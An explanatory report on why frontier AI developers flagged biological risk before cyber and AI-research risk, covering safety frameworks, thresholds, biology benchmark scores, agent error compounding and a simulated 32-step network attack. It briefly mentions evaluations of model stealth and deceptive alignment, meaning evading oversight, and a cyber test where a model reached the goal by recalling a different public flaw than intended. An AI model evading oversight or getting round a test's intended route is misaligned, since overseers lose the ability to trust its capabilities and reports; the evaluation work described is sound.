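# Why frontier AI models were flagged for biological risk before cyber and autonomy risk

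## What was flagged, by whom and in what order

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Before releasing a new model, these three companies test it for a few capabilities that could contribute to deaths or damage on a very large scale. These include helping people make biological or chemical weapons, assisting or carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research without human direction. If the results are worrying enough, the company publishes a warning and adds safeguards.

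Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with new protections against its use for weapons, and OpenAI took similar steps for biology in July. OpenAI issued its first comparable warning about cyberattacks in February 2026. As of autumn 2026, no developer appears to have declared that a model had met its threshold for automated AI research. This order seems odd at first, because writing code is one of the things these models do best and a cyberattack consists largely of code, whereas a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

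### Frameworks, thresholds and flags

Each company works from a safety framework, a written policy that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and names the safeguards that each threshold triggers. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. According to version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), developers with such policies identify the capability levels at which a model without extra protection could pose severe risk, set up procedures to detect when a model reaches them, prepare countermeasures in advance, and involve outside parties where appropriate. Companies write these policies themselves and revise them often. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. A policy change can therefore remove a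 warning from a new model that is just as capable as its predecessor.

A threshold is the level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic calls them Capability Thresholds and ties them to numbered sets of safeguards, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2. ASL-3 is stricter and is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of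 billions of dollars in economic damage.

Deciding that a model has reached a risk threshold takes judgment, so the date of a warning is the date of a decision rather than a direct measurement of the model. At OpenAI, every model that the policy covers goes through automated tests, and for each test the company sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower work such as probing by experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI calls the outcome a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests.

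A "flag" here means a developer's public statement that a model has reached a threshold, may have reached it, or is near it, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

An alert is the weakest kind of flag. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company sets alert thresholds "significantly below" the Critical Capability Levels. As long as a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that nothing it develops before the next scheduled round of tests will reach the critical level. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google can no longer assume this, but the model may still be far short of the critical level. The 2026 framework lets Google respond to an alert by resetting the alert threshold, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the model remains distant from the critical level.

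A developer flags a model as a precaution when it has no proof that the model meets the threshold but cannot rule it out, and it applies the safeguards anyway. Under Anthropic's policy, the stricter standard applies to models that reach its Capability Thresholds and also, as the company explained when it released Claude Opus 4, "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". Google's formal label for this situation is "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level), as described in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The burden of proof under such a rule is on the developer, so inconclusive tests lead to a flag.

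The strongest flag is a finding that a model meets the threshold. None of the four flags that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI raised between spring and August 2025 was such a finding.

### OpenAI's three High thresholds

OpenAI published the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025, just before the flags began. The framework is a good reference point because it defines High thresholds for biology, cyber and AI research in a single table. OpenAI also wrote in it that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon.

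OpenAI rates a model High for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Help is counterfactual only to the extent that the person could not have got it elsewhere, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Safety researchers call this advantage over the internet and other existing tools "uplift". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the field. The threat has to be a known one, so neither the model nor the user needs to invent anything. OpenAI prioritizes the biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses them as the indicator for both fields.

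In cyber, OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this, for example, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Both examples involve the model doing the work itself, so a model that explained hacking very well to a beginner would not obviously qualify, although an equally good biology tutor might meet the High threshold for biology.

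A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This concerns OpenAI's own staff, so outsiders can hardly check it. OpenAI treats High as a milestone on the way to the more dangerous Critical level, where AI research is fully automated. Reaching High would suggest that AI progress may be starting to speed itself up, and by then the company must have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical.

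Reaching the High threshold has different consequences in each domain. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must meet a set security standard and put safeguards against misuse in place before outside release. If it reaches High in cyber, OpenAI must meet both of those requirements and, before using the model on a large scale inside the company, also have safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. High in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls.

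The Critical threshold in cyber is much higher. A model reaches it if, with tools but no human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

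This version sets no threshold for autonomy in the wider sense. OpenAI's separate list of research topics includes a model's ability to pursue long chains of action without direction and its ability to survive and copy itself.

### The flags in order of date

Google raised the earliest of these flags, for cyber risk. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card of 16 April 2025, Google said only that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By 9 May, it had updated the card to report that the model had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, Google's critical level for help with cyberattacks. The model had not reached the level itself, but Google wrote that models might do so in the foreseeable future. Google raised no alert for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, machine-learning research or deceptive alignment, its heading for the risk that a model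 might work against its overseers while appearing to comply.

Later in May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests, most of them about biology, after which the company could not rule out the degree of uplift that ASL-3 is meant for. Anthropic had concluded that ASL-2 was enough for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had warned that the next models might be different. The new restrictions on use covered only CBRN weapons, and Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model to be below the threshold. It also ruled out any need for protections beyond ASL-3.

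On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did not treat the product as High in cyber, although its browser and command line might have led a reader to expect a cyber flag first.

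Google's second flag was both an alert and a precautionary flag. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, reported that this model, a variant of Gemini 2.5 built for longer reasoning, had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. Google could not yet tell whether it had also reached the critical level, and added safeguards while it studied the question. The cyber alert stayed in force.

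By November 2025, Google had reported that further analysis confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level for CBRN. It had also revised its framework to weigh the additional real-world harm expected from a model, whereas earlier assessments had mostly looked at capability in isolation. Under the revised framework, its newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, although Google kept safeguards in place. The model did reach the cyber alert threshold, but scored substantially below the one for machine-learning research.

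OpenAI raised its first High flag in cyber on 5 February 2026, a little under seven months after its first in biology, for a model built to write software and use tools over long tasks. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI used wording close to that of the biology flag, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule this out. It was still treating its recent models as High in biology. On AI self-improvement, by contrast, it wrote that the model "does not reach High capability".

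In the same month, Google released its next model with a model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The model again reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive that tracks changes in companies' published terms.

Google's next flag came in October 2026, with Gemini 4 Argon. According to the company's summary, quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon* by the AI commentator thezvi, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical level for cyber, the critical level for CBRN (here for biological information) and a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. This is a weaker claim than saying the model was near these levels. The stealth item concerns a model's potential to undermine or evade human oversight, so it comes closer to autonomy than any earlier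 flag in this sequence. Google had introduced the type of level used for stealth only that April. On AI research, the headline findings in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) include that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Two weeks after making Argon widely available, Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. It offered Carbon first to a select group of cybersecurity experts, as Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported. Limiting access this way is a safeguard, but it does not count as a flag without a statement about a threshold.

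In order of date, with the status of AI research included, the record runs as follows.

| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Alert: near the threshold |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | Precautionary flag: may have reached the threshold (ASL-3) |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Precautionary flag: may have reached High |
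| 1 August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Alert; may have reached the threshold (Google later concluded it had not) |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | Alert: near the threshold |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN | No flag: below the alert threshold |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | AI research | No flag: below the alert threshold |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Precautionary flag: may have reached High |
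| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | AI self-improvement | No flag: below High |
| February 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Alert: near the threshold |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber; CBRN; stealth and situational awareness | May be near the levels |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | AI research | No significant end-to-end acceleration |

Anthropic and OpenAI flagged biological risk first, but Google's cyber alert came about three months before its CBRN alert and outlasted it. However, the CBRN critical level was the only one Google could not rule out in 2025, so biology also came first at Google if alerts are excluded.

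### Five candidate explanations

Two of the explanations on offer concern what the models could do:

- Much of the knowledge that a would-be maker of a biological weapon lacks exists in writing, and language models learn from writing.
- In biological misuse a human carries out the long practical task with the model as adviser, whereas the thresholds for cyber and AI research largely require the model to do the work itself.

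The other three concern how developers issue flags:

- Developers may have accepted weaker evidence for a flag in biology because the worst outcome there is so much larger.
- The tests may be responsible, either because biological knowledge was easier to test or because good scores made the danger harder to rule out.
- Some frameworks had no threshold for cyber or autonomy at the relevant time, or had recently rewritten it, and a developer cannot announce that a model has reached a line it has not drawn.

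## Biology as knowledge that language models learn from text

The simplest explanation for the early biology flags is that language models learn from writing, and biologists have written down a great deal of what they know. Anthropic's blog post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published a few months after the company's precautionary flag for Claude Opus 4, explains that developers train large language models (LLMs) on vast collections of text, including scientific papers, books and online discussions about biology. A model therefore learns about virology and genetic engineering even though developers do not build it specifically for biology. Anthropic thought people might be surprised by how much this knowledge had grown as the models improved.

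The argument also depends on what a novice lacks. Someone with basic scientific training who tried to make a known biological weapon would need materials, equipment and a lot of advice, such as which instructions to trust and why an experiment failed. As Anthropic pointed out, the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website cannot help in real time with an unfamiliar procedure, as a good enough chatbot can. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which OpenAI published a month before it launched ChatGPT agent, likewise described detailed step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting advice as risky if they reached people who would misuse them. OpenAI was training its models to give the public high-level explanations and to withhold the detail that a novice would need.

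A text model cannot supply materials or a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledged that access to both remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. Anthropic argued that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardized kits and widely available equipment had already weakened it. If that is right, the remaining protection depends more on people lacking know-how, which a language model can provide. Since OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, a model could in principle reach it just by answering questions well.

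### How well the models answer

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, most of which are about lab work that has gone wrong. Each question describes a situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. SecureBio says the test covers virology methods that could be used for research or misused, but leaves out openly hazardous material.

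In tests of this kind, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Experts averaged 22.1% on the VCT. In February 2026, every model for which OpenAI reported a score beat this figure, which the company then called the median for experts in the field. OpenAI's version of the test had 350 questions at the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), released with the company's new flagship model in September, describes the same figure as the mean score of 36 virologists. By then OpenAI was using 322 questions.

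OpenAI runs three other written tests for its High threshold in biology. For ProtocolQA, it took 108 multiple-choice questions from a set by the research organization FutureHouse and removed the answer options. Each question describes a commonly published laboratory protocol with a glaring error added, along with the result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience took the test and had a median score of 42%. In February, all the models OpenAI reported on scored lower.

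TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that are not available online. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had personally used, and changed at least several steps in any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each procedure, based on realistic mistakes. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. The last test consists of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific about practical obstacles to making a biological threat. Its reference score is 80%, which OpenAI obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

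The newest results, from GPT-6 Astra, are as follows.

| Test | Experts' reference score | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% (estimated 80th percentile) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.44% | 63.46% |
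| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% (most common expert answers) | 63.33% | 90.00% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound. This decides the result on the 60-question test, where it raises Astra's score by 16 questions. OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the reference score on three of the four tests and kept treating it as High in biology as a precaution. It also suspects that the 60-question test and TroubleshootingBench are reaching the limit of what they can measure, and may retire both.

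SecureBio's own testing gives similar results. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than any expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave the next model's score as about 54%, along with 68% on World-Class Bio, a written-answer test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Astra scored higher on the VCT (57.8%) but lower on World-Class Bio (61.6%), so not every score is still rising. The comparison with people is rough because many of SecureBio's experts answered only a subset of the questions.

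In June 2026 SecureBio started publishing a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the results of several tests into one score using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI progress. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores have clearly risen across successive generations of models, although some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more often. The index is weaker evidence that models learn biology from text than the written tests are, because it also includes practical computer work such as programming laboratory machines. Models do well at that work too, and in SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks.

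### Why models beat experts on one test and trail them on another

Astra scores about 25 points above the experts' reference score in virology but 13 points below it on ProtocolQA. The experts' scores account for more of this difference than Astra's do. The experts' reference score is 23 points lower in virology than on ProtocolQA, while Astra's score is 14 points higher.

Virologists find the VCT very hard, even though, as Anthropic noted, they answered questions within their own specialties. A test-taker who misjudges even one of as many as ten statements gets no credit for the question. ProtocolQA covers common procedures and glaring errors, and a scientist with years of lab experience has probably seen something similar. Experts therefore seem to have the greatest advantage over models in routine work, while models do best against experts in specialized work. The high scores on World-Class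 Bio fit this pattern.

The answer format might also matter, since recognizing a true statement is usually easier than writing a correct answer. But format cannot be the whole reason, because Astra comfortably beats the reference score on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires written answers.

Astra does worse on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols it cannot have read. A model that only remembered what it had read should do best on ProtocolQA, because developers' training data almost certainly covers common published protocols better than private ones. The gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions, and the expert groups are small. Still, a model that answers about half the questions on unpublished procedures must be doing more than recalling text. The explanation that biology is learned from text fits these results better if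 models learn general patterns from many written accounts of experiments and apply them to new cases.

There seem to be limits to what models can learn about biology from text. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology concerns novel threats or work that the model completes without people. For this threshold, OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Three of them use unpublished data. Astra missed the reference score on all four. On one, where a perfect ranking would score 1, the reference was 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529. OpenAI calls these reference scores preliminary and says they are difficult to set. Even so, models are better at advising on known methods than at predicting unpublished results, as one would expect if most of their biology comes from reading.

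### Whether a written test can reach tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing. If laboratory work depends on it, a model trained on text may lack what a novice needs, and its test scores would overstate how much it can help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial with novices, makes this objection to the VCT and similar tests. These tests do not capture hands-on skills or "somatic tacit knowledge", which is knowledge held in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle. They also do not show whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model and apply it during long, complicated work.

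Defenders of these tests reply that the question writers meant to test tacit knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that VCT questions often rely on it explicitly, and that their writers meant the answers to be impossible to find online. SecureBio calls the VCT its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark". OpenAI had a similar aim for the test it built with Gryphon Scientific. It wanted some questions that an outsider could answer only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and others that only someone who had tried the protocol could answer.

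Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by tacit knowledge. Anthropic uses the term for both skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing a subtle visual cue that a reaction is ready, and received wisdom, such as a step that everyone in a laboratory knows but no protocol mentions. Experts can write down received wisdom when asked, and the people who made these tests asked them to. But a question with a written answer can cover a physical skill only to the extent that someone has put it into words.

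The questions also describe or show the details of a failed experiment that an expert considers important. A novice at the bench would have to notice those details and then describe them to the model. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can diagnose a well-described problem, but weaker evidence that a beginner with the model would solve the same problem in the lab.

Anthropic also doubted that tacit knowledge was as large an obstacle as many people thought. In a laboratory trial with eight people in 2024, even the participants without a model did surprisingly well on basic procedures, and Anthropic found no uplift from the model. This gives the text explanation little support, because if beginners can manage without advice, both tacit knowledge and the model matter less. Anthropic stressed that the trial was small and the tasks were simple.

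The dispute matters less for the order of the flags than for the actual danger. Anthropic and OpenAI made their early biology flags as a precaution, so neither company had to show that a novice with its model would succeed in a laboratory. Models that answered troubleshooting questions better than most specialists made that success hard to rule out.

### Models learn code and security from text too

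The most serious problem for the explanation is that developers also train their models on enormous amounts of code. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, a model that anyone can download, on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with separate procedures for selecting code and scientific material. A further stage added material on competitive programming, software engineering and command-line use. Later, during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the outcomes, Beam made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, with coding among the main subjects. Each stage also included science, but Reflection AI built Beam specifically for coding, reasoning and work with tools.

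OpenAI discloses much less about its training data, but its coding models were probably trained on at least as much code as biology. They were evidently trained on security material too. In one cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra the description of a known software flaw, which the model failed to exploit. Astra then recalled a different flaw that was already public and used it to complete the attack. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model's training may have inflated its score. It also clearly shows the model using security knowledge it had learned from text.

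OpenAI flagged cyber risk almost seven months after biological risk, so suitability to text can't be the whole explanation. By that measure alone, the cyber flag should have come at about the same time or earlier. OpenAI's account of the delay concerns practical skills far more than knowledge. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that they required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding model before the one that OpenAI flagged, fell short on consistency. It already knew a great deal about breaking into software, scoring 87% in a test on real flaws in web applications, against 90% for its successor.

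The argument also assumes that good advice can be enough to reach the biology threshold but not the cyber threshold. OpenAI's definitions of High support this assumption, and its tests in February 2026 followed the same division. Models answered questions in the biology tests but had to break into software or computer networks in the cyber tests. With this assumption, the argument can explain why OpenAI flagged biology before cyber. The models learned about both subjects from text, but this knowledge counted for more toward the biology threshold because a person would do the remaining work.

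The explanation could still hold if advice on biological weapons was scarcer than advice on hacking before chatbots existed, because equally good answers would then give more uplift in biology. This is plausible, and it fits OpenAI's choice to measure assistance against the tools available in 2021. But the written tests cannot confirm it, because they compare models with experts rather than with what a novice could find elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but all the tasks were in biology. Supporting the claim about scarcity would require the same comparison for hacking.

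Without either addition, the fact that models learn from text suggests that cyber risk would come first. Code is text that a computer can run, so a model that writes it can act on the world directly. In August 2026, SecureBio, which works on biological risk, wrote that dangerous cyber capabilities had come first because harm from biology still requires someone to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, had by then alarmed policymakers with its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In September 2026, OpenAI found that Astra met its Critical threshold in cyber. OpenAI still flagged the same model only at High in biology, as a precaution, although it had beaten most experts on three of the four written tests.

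## Biological misuse leaves the long task to a human

Someone using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon would still have to obtain the materials, carry out the procedures and decide what to do when one failed. The model would only answer questions, whereas in an automated cyberattack it has to do the whole job. If models can give good answers well before they can finish long tasks, they will reach a biology threshold based on answers before a cyber threshold based on finished tasks. This holds even if models know as much about hacking as about virology, which was a problem for the argument from text.

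### Advising and executing

A model that advises a human can be useful even when some of its answers are wrong. One wrong answer does not make the next one wrong, and the user can ask again, look elsewhere, or see the experiment fail and tell the model what happened. GPT-6 Astra answered only about half of OpenAI's virology and unpublished-protocol questions correctly, and OpenAI still treated it as High in biology. Novices are worse than experts at spotting bad advice, so wrong answers hinder them more, but do not necessarily end the project.

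An agent, a model that uses tools to act over many steps, has nobody to catch its mistakes. If it misreads a network at the fifth step, it bases the sixth on that error. An agent that got only half of its steps right would almost never finish a long task.

In cyber, a model can carry out its own advice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write scripts and run them on demand. A language model cannot do the equivalent in a laboratory without equipment it can control.

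OpenAI's thresholds mostly follow this division. A model reaches High in biology by helping a novice, while both of OpenAI's examples of High in cyber involve automation. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy without setting a threshold for it, and defines it as carrying out a sequence of actions long enough to realize a High-level threat "without being directed by a human". Its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement also requires fully automated AI research.

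The division is not perfectly clean, though. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement describes an assistant to human researchers, although an assistant as good as a mid-career engineer would have to finish pieces of engineering as well as answer questions. The cyber threshold is a bigger difficulty. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) defines a model as High in cyber if it could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, so a very good adviser could qualify. But the adviser would have to be useful in a sophisticated operation, while the biology threshold concerns a beginner and a known threat. Part of the gap between the two thresholds therefore comes from how hard the assisted task is, whoever carries it out.

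### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose an agent must get all 32 steps of a task right, and an error at one step doesn't affect the others. Its chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 32nd power, which is about 19% at 95% per step and about 72% at 99%.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Length of task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | about 14 steps |
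| 99% | 72% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | about 693 steps |

A small improvement on single steps, from 95% to 99%, makes the agent almost four times as likely to finish this task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this effect by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they could fail only in carrying out the plan. Larger models completed far more turns correctly, even when small models were almost perfect on a single turn. A model could therefore know enough to attack a network some time before it became reliable enough to carry out the attack.

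Error recovery changes these figures a great deal. If an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five, only 1% of steps end the attempt, and its chance of finishing rises from 19% to 72%.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models erred more often when their input contained their own earlier errors. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before acting reduced it. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on individual cyber tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or deal with errors that their own actions produced.

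How well agents recover from mistakes is still in dispute. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that results on software and research tasks fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord thought this suggested that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He later changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate and that the rate falls as they proceed.

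Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the usual data cannot show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. The long tasks that agents complete tend to be easy for their length, so the failure rate can appear to decline even if it is constant within every task. Zhao instead compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence of a decline. For five leading models in an older dataset, the results pointed the other way, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify.

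Another experiment, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), collected 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length and compared how well three curves fitted the results. The curve with a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a certain length and then dropped sharply. The simple multiplication is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it can be badly wrong for a particular agent and task.

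### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built an exercise of this length. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network, from initial exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first model to complete all 32 steps. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

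| Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

In the April tests, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. An agent that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would average about 15 steps before its first failure and would finish roughly one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 averaged slightly more steps but never finished. Perhaps some of the hardest steps come late, but this could also be chance, since an agent with a one-in-five chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about a tenth of the time.

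The comparison is also loose because a failed step did not have to end the attempt. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. They could keep retrying until they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and they were still making progress as they approached it. On a defended network, failed attempts might lead to discovery, and reliability at each step would matter much more. AISI therefore said that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

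OpenAI had raised its precautionary flag for cyber two months before AISI reported the first complete attack. The flagged model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was among those that had not completed the exercise in AISI's tests, so OpenAI raised the flag before the model had shown it could finish even an undefended attack of this length. This is consistent with the explanation, because OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out High.

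### Time horizons and the dates of the flags

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research nonprofit METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Models that succeed are typically several times faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours.

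| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Precautionary flags around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 1.7 hours | Anthropic's for CBRN, on this model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.6 hours | OpenAI's for biology, on ChatGPT agent in July |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | OpenAI's for cyber, on GPT-5.3-Codex |

METR (2026) published the first two figures in January. On 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. METR (2026) explained later that month that the correction lowered them by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction, so correcting the other two would not shrink the rise. Leaving out the publicly available tasks made more difference, lowering the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

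The dates fit the explanation but only weakly support it. The biology flags came when leading models had horizons of a few hours, and the cyber flag came when the longest horizon was several times that. Flat horizons would have counted against the explanation, but almost every measure of AI capability rose over those nine months, so any later flag would have coincided with longer horizons. The rise also doesn't explain why a cyber flag was due at 12 hours rather than 4. In addition, the last row pairs an OpenAI flag with an Anthropic model.

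The measurements are rough. METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to just over 12. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in a separate note METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. AISI measured cyber tasks separately, and in February 2026 it estimated that the length of task that models completed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This estimate is closer to the subject of OpenAI's flag, but it has the same weakness as evidence about the date.

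A success rate of 50% is also low for an attacker who must avoid detection. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's time horizon was a little over an hour in METR's standard analysis. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, an offensive cyber operation can take an expert weeks or months, although models can now chain tasks into complete operations.

OpenAI's own account is better evidence than the dates. On 10 December 2025, it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the "forcing function" was "the model's ability to work for extended periods of time" (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). Axios linked this to brute-force attacks, which try many possibilities. Matin said such attacks would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment.

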